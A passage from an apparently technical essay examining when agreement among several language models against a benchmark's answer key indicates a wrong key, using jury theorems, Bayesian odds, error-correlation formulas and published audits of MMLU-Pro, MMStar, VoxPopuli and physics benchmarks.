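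Suppose the pair agreed against the key on all of the roughly 200 MMLU items with wrong keys. Removing those items would lower the rate from 60% to 56%. For pairs one standard deviation above average accuracy, which jointly miss only about 1,250 items, the rate would fall from 74% to 69%, still well above the 52% for the less accurate pairs. So if the estimate of 200 is right, wrong keys explain at most about a quarter of the difference between these two groups.

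Other defects could explain more of the difference. If models also agreed against the key on half of MMLU's roughly 350 unclear questions, correcting for this would lower the rate for the more accurate pairs to about 62% and remove about half of the difference. Models still share real errors after these corrections, but how fast the sharing grows with accuracy is less certain.

For today's leading models, the calculation gives the opposite result. On a ten-option test with 5% wrong keys, two independent models with a true accuracy of 95% would each score about 90%. Their both-wrong agreement rate would be about 88%, against 11% by chance, and nearly all of that agreement would come from the wrong keys. A researcher who extended Kim and colleagues' trend line to such models could find a steep rise in shared errors where none had occurred.

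More recent comparisons use stronger models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 on three datasets of factual statements and divides their observed agreement on wrong answers by the agreement expected from chance. The ratio is above 1 for all three datasets. Dividing by expected agreement doesn't correct for wrong reference answers, because these raise the observed agreement without raising the expected agreement in proportion.

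Researchers can test for this distortion by recomputing the rate on items whose keys people have checked, such as those judged error-free in MMLU-Redux. Without such a check, they can't tell how much of the apparent model error is label error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its study of seven open-weight judges. On the items where the judges disagreed most, the researchers found published labels that were difficult to settle. They had not audited the labels systematically, so part of what they attribute to model error may be annotation error.

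Some answer keys contain the models' own errors. Kim and colleagues made such a key from one model's answers and rescored all the other models against it. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key generally scored higher than they had on the official key, because they got credit for mistakes they shared with it. More accurate models scored too low, because they lost credit wherever they were right and the key was wrong. Since the substitute key marks the shared mistakes as correct, they drop out of the both-wrong agreement rate.

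### Raw answers and baselines in the MMStar audit

Even with a perfect key, independent random choice is a weak baseline. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) had 32 models label items from three language-understanding datasets. All 32 disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If the models erred independently, multiplying their error rates would predict far fewer than one such item in each dataset. The paper points out that some items are harder than others, which is enough to make errors cluster without any more specific link between the models. Wrong human labels would have the same effect.

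Models' answers can also match because of habits such as favouring the option in a certain position. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) therefore compared agreement among GPT and Claude models with a baseline that preserves how often each model chooses each answer. For the two smaller of the three Claude models, shared wrong answers still exceeded this baseline.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking benchmarks that includes a baseline of this kind. The researchers tried the tool on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images, using saved answers from three models: InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano. When two models were both wrong by the key, they chose the same option in 64 to 74% of cases, depending on the pair. Shuffling answers across items, which keeps each model's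 overall habits but breaks the link between the two models' answers to the same question, lowered the rate to 26 to 27%.

The shuffled rate is close to one in four, whereas random choice among three wrong options would give one in three. This is probably because the two answers can come from items with different keyed letters, which makes all four letters possible. Shuffling only among items with the same keyed letter would avoid this. The choice of baseline matters little here, since 64% is about twice even the higher one.

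The audit also depends on how the tool handles the models' answers. An early version overwrote some of them with answers from the key, so models that had contradicted the key appeared to agree with it. That version found only 12 items on which all the models chose the same option against the key. When Degtiarev and colleagues fixed the fault and kept the raw answers, the number rose to 134. The first result would not have looked wrong to a reader, because 12 conflicts in 1,500 items is plausible for a carefully built benchmark.

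Unreadable answers also need a rule. On about 10% of items, gpt-5-nano replied in free prose from which the program couldn't extract a letter. Degtiarev and colleagues left these replies out of the vote instead of counting them as wrong. This avoids mistaking an unreadable reply for a wrong answer, but it can bias the results because the omitted replies aren't a random sample. It also means that a "unanimous" answer may come from only two models. Of the 134 items, 117 have readable answers from all three models and 17 have readable answers from only two.

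The 134 items, 8.9% of MMStar, are candidates for review that nobody has yet checked. They are most common among questions about what an image shows, reaching 14.4% for fine detail, and least common in mathematics and reasoning, at 4.4 to 6.8%. This may be because people labelled fine visual details carelessly, or because three small models misread the same details in the same way. Degtiarev and colleagues note that the overall rate is of the same order as the error rate other researchers found when they relabelled MMStar, but similar rates don't show that the two groups found the same items.

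*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gives the same warning about counts of flagged items. On two GPQA Diamond items, all seven runs agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The researchers checked three suspicious items by hand, including one of those two. They found independent support for the key being wrong on that one, while another was ambiguous and the last repeated a distractor. They also reported their results with and without the 140 flagged questions. Removing these changed the average accuracy gap between two of their methods only from 4.1 to 4.4 percentage points, so their conclusion about the gap didn't depend on whether the flags were right.

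Degtiarev and colleagues are cautious about the 134 candidates because the match rate is 64 to 74%, and models that often make the same mistake will sometimes make it unanimously. But they calculated that rate with the same answer key. If the key is wrong on many of the 134 items, the models' matching answers on those items are correct, and the match rate for real mistakes is lower than 64 to 74%. The rate can't show how many of the candidates are shared errors until someone has checked them.

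## What agreement against the key proves: the argument and its premises

Suppose five models all answer 209.1 metres to the hawk question, while the key has 198.7. Most people would suspect the key, because five separate calculations are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. This reasoning resembles a *jury theorem*, a result about how often a group of voters picks the right answer. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved the first one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a majority vote between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

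For a panel of models and a disputed key, the argument has four premises:

1. The item has exactly one right answer.
2. Each model is more likely to give that answer than any particular false one.
3. The models' errors have no common cause.
4. The key is fallible.

If all four premises hold, the models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer, while a single mistake is enough to make the key wrong. Their agreement against the key is then evidence that the key is wrong.

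### One right answer

In a separate review, *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of these results. An ambiguous item doesn't satisfy it. On the carriage question, 80% of models answered $105 and the key gave $75. Both answers were defensible, so the models' agreement couldn't prove the key false.

Someone who only wants to find items that need repair may not mind, since an ambiguous item needs repair too. But the models can also agree against the key when nothing is wrong with the item. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers answer the 198 items of GPQA Diamond. On six items, all four gave the same answer and the grading program marked it wrong. Liu inspected all six and found that two were grader errors. In one, the models answered "1, 2, and 4" and the key had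 "1, 2, 4".

A third case is debatable. The models answered 1900 kJ/mol, and the key has 11.44 kJ/g, which Liu describes as the same energy converted to a per-gram basis. Liu counts this as a shared error because all four models defaulted to the molar unit, but their answer is false only if the question asks for a value per gram. So in up to three of the six cases, the models may have gotten only the form of the answer wrong.

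### Each model favours the true answer

*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended Condorcet's theorem from two options to many, where the option with the most votes wins. With more than two options, a voter no longer needs to be right more than half the time. If each model in a large panel picked the true answer with probability 40% and the three distractors with probabilities 25%, 20% and 15%, and the models erred independently, the true answer would almost certainly get the most votes.

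But this has to be true of the disputed item, and a model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee it. If most models subtract the refractive indices in the lens question instead of dividing them, each model is more likely to choose 25.2 inches than the correct 35.2, and a larger panel makes the wrong answer more likely to win the majority. Researchers also single out disputed items because the models' answers differed from the key, which selects for questions that models tend to get wrong as well as questions with wrong keys.

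High accuracy limits how many traps there can be, but too loosely to help much. If every model in a panel answers 90% of the sound items correctly, they can still all share a false answer on up to 10% of them, and wrong keys are usually much rarer than that.

### No common cause of error

Jurors see only the evidence presented in court, so if that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption therefore fails in courtrooms and on many expert panels. That assumption requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes, but in these settings the latest common cause is the shared evidence. Adding jurors gives a more reliable reading of what the evidence suggests without improving the evidence.

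Models that answer the same item share its wording and its distractors, and they have probably learned from much of the same text. They can also share a way of setting up a problem. In another of Liu's six cases, about a particle accelerator, all four models handled the timing of the accelerating voltage in the same way and arrived at 2,500 revolutions. The key has 3,536. (Liu took the key to be right and did not report an independent check.)

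Models can have good average scores and still make errors from a common cause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 90% of items are ordinary, and each model gets 95% of them right. The other 10% contain a trap, and each model gets only 20% of those right. The models err independently on any single item, but their errors correlate at 0.46 across the whole test because they tend to fail on the same items. If all the errors on each trap item go to the same wrong option, five models will all choose it on about a third of the trap items, or 3.3% of the test.

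This example shows what Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in an earlier working paper, call a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. The models are independent on each item, but usually wrong on the trap items. They are right 87.5% of the time across the whole test, but at that level they aren't independent.

No real panel is fully independent, but a second model can still add information. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, scored one model's answers by how improbable they were under another model. On MMLU, with right and wrong defined by the official key, this score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a score that used only the first model's own uncertainty. The argument against the key can also hold despite some dependence, but it needs unanimous shared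 errors to be rare compared with wrong keys. A calculation can show how rare they must be.

### The probability of a wrong key

The remaining premise, that the key is fallible, is true of benchmarks in general, but how fallible it is varies a great deal. In Gema and colleagues' samples of 100 items per subject, virology had 33 wrong keys and philosophy had none. The strength of the argument depends on this rate and on two others:

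- w is the share of items whose key is wrong;
- u is the share of those items on which every model gives the true answer;
- s is the share of items with a correct key on which every model gives the same false answer.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the key is wrong, given that the whole panel agrees against it, are

odds = (w × u) / ((1 − w) × s).

The top line is the share of all items on which the panel agrees against a wrong key, and the bottom line is the share on which it agrees against a correct key. The inputs below are illustrative, not measured.

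Suppose 3% of keys are wrong, and the panel unanimously gives the true answer on 60% of those items. A test of 10,000 items then has 300 wrong keys, and the panel contradicts 180 of them.

Now suppose that five models err independently on 20% of items and spread their errors evenly over three distractors. Each model picks a given distractor with probability 0.2/3, or 6.7%. All five pick it with probability (0.2/3)⁵, and there are three distractors, so s = 3 × (0.2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.000004, or 4 in a million. Among the 9,700 items with correct keys, the expected number of shared errors is 0.04. The odds in favour of a wrong key are about 4,700 to 1.

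(The 60% is too high for models like these. Five independent models with 80% accuracy would all be right on only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of items. Using 33% lowers the odds to about 2,600 to 1, which makes no practical difference.)

The result changes completely if the models share more errors:

| Unanimous shared errors on items with correct keys | Wrong keys contradicted, per 10,000 items | Correct keys contradicted, per 10,000 items | Probability that a contradicted key is wrong |
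|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (independent errors) | 180 | 0.04 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 180 | 97 | 65% |
| 5% | 180 | 485 | 27% |

With these values of w and u, the two explanations are equally likely when s is about 1.9%. If s is higher, a unanimous panel is more likely to be wrong than the key is.

The share of wrong keys matters just as much. If s is 1% and a third of the keys are wrong, as in the virology sample, a unanimous vote against a key means there is a 97% probability that the key is wrong. If only 0.3% of the keys are wrong, that probability is 15%. A reviewer should therefore give the same vote much more weight in parts of a benchmark where wrong keys are common.

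Unclear items are another possible explanation. Suppose 2% of items are unclear, and the whole panel settles on a reading that contradicts the key on 30% of these. If 3% of keys are wrong and s is 1%, then when the panel contradicts a key, there is a 54% chance that the key is wrong, an 18% chance that the item is unclear, and a 28% chance that the models share an error. The panel's agreement is therefore better evidence that the item is defective in one of the first two ways (72%) than that its key is wrong.

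No one can measure s without checking the items, but a researcher can count m, the share of all items on which the panel agrees against the key. The probability of a wrong key is then roughly w × u / m. For Liu's four models, m was 0.4% on the competition problems of MATH-500, 1.4% on GSM8K, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro items. If w × u is 1.8%, as in the example, a contradicted key has a 60% chance of being wrong on GPQA and a 13% chance on MMLU-Pro. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, m is below 1.8%, so the example's value of w × u must be too high for those tests.

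These figures are upper limits on the real rate of shared errors. Liu lowers the GPQA figure to 2.0% by leaving out the two grader errors, but reports no similar check for the other benchmarks and no audit of the keys. The MMLU-Pro figure is also doubtful because the panel's most common answer matched the key on only 46% of the sample, although GPT-4o had scored 72.6% on the full benchmark in 2024. On GPQA, the panel's most common answer matched the key 37% of the time. The GPQA answers that Liu quotes are numbers and phrases instead of option letters, so the models may not have seen the options. If they didn't, many answers marked wrong might not be real errors.

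### Why more models add little

Adding models to a panel makes accidental agreement rarer, but it doesn't remove an error that all models make. Suppose a misconception leads every available model to the same false answer on 1% of the items with correct keys. Then s can't fall below 1%, however large the panel, and in the example the probability of a wrong key can't rise above 65%. That probability may even fall as models are added, because a larger panel is less often unanimous on a right answer.

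Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes. Score each model 1 on an item if it errs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that these scores have the same variance v for all n models, and that any two models' scores have correlation ρ. Then, as the derivation in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the share of models that err has variance

(1/n²) × [n × v + n(n − 1) × ρ × v] = v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

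For independent models the variance would be v divided by their number. The panel's average therefore varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10/6.4, or about 1.6 votes. A hundred are worth 1.66, and no number of them can exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. With an average error correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Five of them were worth 1.96, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes.

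Choosing models from different developers makes their errors only somewhat more independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a model from a new family added more than a new prompt did. But in Kohli's panel, family made little difference, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers.

Kohli's nine models gave a unanimous answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those (9.1%) it differed from the human majority. Kohli estimates that independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers. The 9.1% may overstate model error, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the majority label may not be the only defensible answer to those. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the dependence between the models. On the 179 items where at least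 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

The effective number of votes helps decide whether a larger panel is worth the cost, but it can't replace the number of models in the probability calculation. It describes the variance of an average, and does so exactly only if all the models' errors have equal variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* points out. The chance that a whole panel picks the same false answer also depends on which false answers the models prefer.

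The correlation also has to be between the models' errors, not their votes, because accurate models vote alike just by being right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* therefore computes the dependence between repeated judgments separately for correct and incorrect responses. Wrong answers in the key inflate the error correlation, as they do the both-wrong agreement rate.

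Adding models can make the most common answer more accurate when the wrong answers are spread out. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Liu raised the accuracy of the most common answer from 41% to 73% by going from two models to six. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that both fail on a problem could give any of hundreds of wrong numbers.

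### A false consensus needs one tempting answer

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove a result about how wrong answers must be distributed for a consensus to be false. In their experiments, a single model reads the same chart drawn in eight styles. The proof assumes only that the answers are independent draws from one distribution, so it also covers a panel of interchangeable models.

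Let p be the probability of the true answer and β the probability of the most popular false one. The most popular answer overall has probability p or β, whichever is larger, and if that answer is false, its probability is β. So a panel can agree strongly and be wrong only if most of its models give the same false answer. If their errors are spread over several false answers, the panel may still be wrong, but it won't agree strongly.

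Khanbayov and Kurban turn this into a threshold. They call errors diffuse at level L if the most popular false answer gets at most 1/L of the total probability of error, that is, if β ≤ (1 − p)/L. Any false answer then has probability at most 1/L, so an answer with a higher probability must be true. If errors spread evenly over three distractors, L is 3, and agreement above one third proves an answer true. If L is 2, agreement must exceed one half. If L is 1, every error may fall on the same false answer, so even unanimous agreement doesn't prove that answer true.

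L depends on which answer is true, which is the point in dispute. If the key is right and the whole panel agrees on a different answer, all the errors are on one option and L is 1. A researcher can estimate L from other items with known answers, but must then assume that the disputed item resembles them. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, when the leading answer was false, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. Those values correspond to thresholds of 67 to 75%, and items with a lower L would need a higher threshold.

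Small panels also make answers look more concentrated than they are. If four answers have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the most common answer in a sample will have an average share of 67% in samples of two and 54% in samples of eight, both above the highest true probability of 50%.

Liu's formula combines concentration with correlation. It gives each item its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. For M models with average accuracy a and error correlation ρ, and with k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all of them err is

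E = ∏ⱼ₌₀ᴹ⁻¹ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j).

If erring models choose the three distractors with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the rate of unanimous shared errors is s = (q₁ᴹ + q₂ᴹ + q₃ᴹ) × E.

Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between model families. At that correlation, E is 5.3% for five models that are each 80% accurate. It would be 0.03% if their errors were independent. The formula also implies that all five are right on 60% of items, which matches the value of u in the example. The next table keeps the share of wrong keys at 3%.

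| Share of errors on the most tempting distractor | Unanimous shared errors, independent models | Unanimous shared errors, correlation 0.47 | Probability of a wrong key, correlation 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (even spread) | 0.0004% | 0.07% | 97% |
| 70% | 0.005% | 0.9% | 68% |
| 90% | 0.02% | 3.1% | 37% |

So correlated errors weaken the argument only slightly when they are spread across several distractors, but much more when most of them fall on one. Across seven benchmarks, the formula's predictions of the unanimous error rate were off by 0.9 percentage points on average. This is a good fit, though Liu measured the formula's inputs on the same benchmarks with the same unaudited keys. A simpler version with only one tempting answer predicted 41% for MMLU-Pro, while the measured rate was 14.3%.

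Some benchmarks, such as GSM-MC, have tempting distractors by design because their distractors come from models' own wrong answers. Wrong answers can also cluster on one distractor in other benchmarks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed an item chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average.

Training can concentrate errors further. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one model on its own majority answers and tested it on kinds of chart left out of the training. In all five runs, its answers agreed with each other more often and were less accurate. If developers train new models on answers that existing models agree on, panels could become more unanimous without becoming more accurate.

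### Memorised keys and widespread misconceptions

Models may have seen a benchmark's key during training, which seems to strengthen the case against the key when a whole panel of models contradicts it. A model that has memorised the key tends to repeat it, so the panel agreed on a different answer despite any memorisation.

Whether that makes the agreement better evidence depends on how the memory works. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) describes a simple classifier that stores its training examples in a table. For an example in the table, it returns the stored label, even a wrong one. For a new example, it returns the majority label among similar ones, so it can do well on new examples despite having memorised errors. If a panel of such classifiers agreed against a key, that would show that at least some of them hadn't been trained on the item, not that they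 had overridden a stored label.

The same point applies to the calculation, even though language models are not lookup tables. Suppose that memorisation makes at least one model repeat the key on half of all items, whether the key is right or wrong. Then u falls from 60% to 30%, and s falls from 1% to 0.5%. The panel contradicts half as many keys, but the probability that a contradicted key is wrong stays at 65%.

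The probability of a wrong key rises only if memorisation prevents more shared errors than correct objections. That is plausible for a question like the hawk problem, where a model can work out the answer and may give that result instead of a faintly memorised key. A model that is guessing is less likely to depart from the key it memorised. If memorisation cut u to 40% and s to 0.25%, the probability would be 83%.

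Models can also remember the answer from a more accurate key. SciBench has the correct answer to the hawk problem, and a panel of five models that had all learned it there would contradict MMLU-Pro's key without calculating anything. Their agreement would then be no better evidence than SciBench alone.

If the text that models learn from repeats a misconception often enough, they may all give it as the answer even when the key is correct. Memorising the key would prevent this error only if it outweighed the misconception. The risk is greatest for questions that models answer from recall, because they have no calculation to check the misconception against. For such questions s may be several per cent, and at 5% the probability in the example that the key is wrong is only 27%.

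## What reviewers found when they checked the disputed items

To find out how often a disputed key is wrong, people have to adjudicate the items, which means deciding which answer is right from evidence other than the models' votes. The share of flagged items that they find defective is the *confirmation rate*. In published audits it ranges from under a quarter to over nine tenths, partly because the auditors chose their items differently and counted different things as defects.

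### Unanimous and nearly unanimous panels

The strictest audits look only at items on which practically every model gives the same answer. Six of the seven MMLU-Pro items (86%) on which at least 36 of Bradley's 37 models agreed against the key were defective. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to over 99%. Agreement this strong was rare, even though the models often shared wrong answers. Every pair of models missed at least 994 of the same items and gave the same answer on them more often than chance would predict, typically by about 13 standard deviations.

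Land and Bikel used a larger panel of 108 models that write text and six that only score replies. On 1,685 of their 20,986 items, all 108 text-writing models gave the same answer, and on 27 of these that answer differed from the official one. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 by hand, judged the official label wrong on 22, and called the other five subjective, meaning that either reply could reasonably win.

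All 27 items ask a model to pick the best of two or more replies. Of these, 24 come from RM-Bench, two from RewardBench 2 and one from the original RewardBench. Because 25 of the items have only two replies, agreement against the label is much less surprising than in MMLU-Pro, where models have to agree on one of nine wrong options. One question about a fraction appears four times and three other prompts appear twice each, so there are only 21 different prompts.

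Many of the verdicts depend on how much a reader values detail. In 14 of the 22 items with a "wrong" label, the official winner is a very short reply, often a single sentence, and the loser is a full answer. For a question about making escargot, the winner sums up the recipe in one sentence, while the loser gives ingredients, an oven temperature and a baking time. In its hardest setting, RM-Bench deliberately pairs a terse reply with a longer, formatted one that contains a flaw, to test whether a model prefers style to substance. A defender of the benchmark could therefore argue that all 108 models share a bias towards length.

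Land and Bikel respond that the builders often shortened the winning replies until they were no longer useful, and that a detailed reply with a small flaw is therefore better. This argument is convincing for a prompt asking for a sorting algorithm in the programming language Lean 4, where the official winner describes the algorithm in one sentence and contains no code. It is less convincing for a prompt asking for an explanation of the finite element method, where the winner is a one-sentence definition.

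Only six of the 22 involve an error that a reader could check. In one, the task is to solve t + c = −(1/C) ln|cv + 9.806| for v. The official winner confuses c with C, while the rejected reply correctly gets v = (e^(−C(t + c)) − 9.806)/c. Another official winner recommends commands that don't exist. The other four are versions of the fraction question, in which the official winner miscopies 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5) as 1 + 2/3 + 4/5 but still reaches the correct value, 29/19. The 27 items are therefore weak evidence about exam answer keys.

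None of the 27 items comes from Land and Bikel's multiple-choice sets, which have about 6,400 items. Those sets contain wrong keys, including the one for the GSM-MC item about Sasha's basketball games, but at least one of the 108 models matched that key. The panel includes very small models, which often guess. If ten models guess at random among four options, the chance that at least one picks the keyed answer is 94%. Requiring unanimity from a large, mixed panel therefore excludes most multiple-choice items with wrong keys.

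A small panel of capable models avoids this problem. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) used four speech-recognition models to find errors in VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings. A model loses marks for each word that differs from the official transcripts. Lebryk and colleagues flagged a change to a transcript only if all four models made it. They found 1,113 such changes in 745 clips, or 40% of the test clips. A little over half replaced one word with another, and the rest added or removed words.

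People had already corrected part of the test set by hand. On that part, 93% of the flagged changes also appeared in the human corrections, and the human corrections that the panel missed mostly concerned formatting. The rate is high partly because a model that mishears a word could write any of thousands of others, so four models seldom make the same mistake by accident, and partly because the transcripts have many simple errors. For example, they often leave out courtesies, shortening "Thank you, Mr. President" to "Mr. President".

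The results also depended on the choice of models. Lebryk and colleagues picked the panel for its accuracy on individual speech sounds. Several other models with high benchmark scores tended to reproduce the transcripts' errors. These models could transcribe the speech correctly when given only a short stretch of audio around an error, but they reverted to the official wording when given the full clip. A panel of such models would have flagged far fewer of the wrong transcripts.

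### Looser rules

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) reviewed every label that a small ensemble of models rejected, however narrowly. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, a collection in which each example pairs a source passage with a second text and is labeled by whether the second text is factually consistent with the passage. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 judged each example with four different prompts, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. The label with the higher average probability was the ensemble's answer, and that average was its confidence.

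The published rates imply that the ensemble rejected 182 of the 640 labels. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples, first separately and then together, without seeing the original label or the models' answer. They agreed with the models on 84 examples, or 46%. The rate was 62% for dialogue, 46% for fact verification, 43% for summaries and 28% for paraphrases. In one dialogue example, the passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the second text is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the ensemble gave 98% to "consistent", and the researchers agreed with the ensemble.

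Nahum and colleagues sorted the disputes by the models' confidence and found that the experts sided with the models more often as confidence rose. When confidence exceeded 95%, the original label was wrong in over two thirds of cases. At lower confidence, the models were sometimes right in fewer than half. This is the clearest evidence in these audits that stronger disagreement leads to more confirmed errors, because the task and the experts stayed the same.

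The experts were not perfectly reliable either, agreeing on 76% of the examples before they discussed their differences and 93% afterwards. Most of the labels they changed went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", which suggests that one expert had noticed a contradiction the other had missed. An audit with a single expert could have produced a noticeably different confirmation rate.

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%, but part of this gain comes from the method. Each label has only two possible values, so every correction changed it to the ensemble's answer, and GPT-4 was half of the ensemble. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the ensemble accepted it, so any errors the models shared with the original annotators remain. Accuracy rose from 52% to 55% for Llama 3, which was not in the ensemble, and fell from 76% to 73% for DeBERTa-v3, a smaller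 model the researchers had trained on the uncorrected labels.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used the loosest rule for choosing which items to check. They inspected every item that at least one of several leading models missed, in samples from 15 older benchmarks. They corrected wrong keys and removed items with an unclear or contradictory question to produce "platinum" versions, clean enough that a perfect score is possible. One item from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, says that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags of cookies there are, but its key is 2.

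They then counted how many of the models' apparent errors disappeared:

| Benchmark | Share of apparent errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|
| SingleEq (simple arithmetic) | 93% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 10% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 5% |
| Two sets of logic puzzles | 0% |

These percentages count a defective item once for every model that missed it, so an item that 20 models missed has 20 times the weight of an item that one model missed. They are therefore not confirmation rates. In GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues found 27 defective items among 300, one with a wrong key and 26 with a faulty question. After the clean-up, the average model's misses fell only from 10.1 to 5.2, so it had matched the key on about 22 of the 27 defective items, probably because it usually read an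 unclear question as the author had. Reviewers checked an item if even one model differed from the key, so they caught many defects that a search for agreement against the key would have missed.

The Winograd set also includes a sound item on which most of the 24 models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, gave the same wrong answer. Someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". The question is whether "it" means the pen or the coffee, and these models chose the pen.

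### One model that fails every attempt

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues reviewed six physics benchmarks with a team from Yale and other institutions. Faculty members and graduate researchers judged questions from their own subfields. For four of the benchmarks, they examined only questions on which the evaluator had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. This rule does not require GPT-5.6-Sol to give the same answer each time, or other models to agree with it.

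Repeated attempts by one model are also much weaker evidence than the same number of answers from different models. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passage and with the options shuffled. On three of them, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. In one example from the physics audit, a question about vacuum diagrams, all four attempts by GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors.

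The reviewers sorted each failure into one of three categories. They examined 202 questions' worth of results for HLE-Physics, the physics part of a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 for each of the others:

| Benchmark | Questions failed on every attempt | Defective item | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
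| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |

UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and PHYBench, which draw on or resemble existing exercises and exams, account for 152 failures. The model was at fault in only four. In 91, the question and key were sound, but the evaluator rejected a correct answer. The remaining 57, or 38% of the total, came from defective items. In one PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key has √6P/18. These are equal, but the evaluator compares how expressions are written, so it gave the answer no credit.

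In HLE-Physics, 88% of the failures involved a defective item, meaning one with a wrong key, contradictory conditions, ambiguous wording or missing assumptions. The reviewers checked the question and the key first and recorded any defect they found, whether or not the model's answer was right. Ansari and colleagues say the model was right and the key was wrong in many cases, but the 86 defective items may include some that the model also got wrong.

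Like the carriage question, a question from CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, has two defensible answers. It asks for the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins but does not say which of two standard conventions to use. One writes the interaction with Pauli matrices and the other with spin operators, which are half as large. The interaction multiplies two of them, so the two energies differ by a factor of four.

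Other models also did badly on the 86 defective HLE-Physics questions. Ansari and colleagues removed these questions and tested the models on the remaining 116. If the models scored the same on those 116 before the clean-up, the published averages imply that Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 scored only about 8 to 12% on the 86. Models from four developers therefore failed most of the same questions. Wrong answer keys would cause this, but so would unclear questions that the models answered differently from each other.

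GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the clean-up. The increase depends entirely on the reviewers' verdicts, so it is not separate evidence for them. If a model scores 47.3% on 202 questions and zero on 86 of them, removing those 86 raises its score to 82.3%. The reviewers also had no reason to look for defects in the questions GPT-5.6-Sol had answered correctly.

For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, the reviewers examined questions the model had answered correctly as well as those it had failed. They repaired 29 of the CMT-Benchmark questions and discarded one, so 60% had some defect. They did not have CritPt's official solutions, so they worked out their own for 56 of its 70 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% against these solutions on the unrepaired questions, while Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models,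 had reported 32% for all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in grading, but without the official solutions they could not rule out that errors in the official answers caused some of it.

### Why the confirmation rates differ

| Benchmark | What led to a review | Who judged | Items judged defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli | All 4 models made the same change | Human annotators | 93% of changes, in the part they had corrected |
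| HLE-Physics | One model failed every attempt | Physicists | 86 of 98 (88%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 36 or 37 of 37 models gave the same answer | Participants in a public thread | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| UGPhysics | One model failed every attempt | Physicists | 18 of 22 (82%) |
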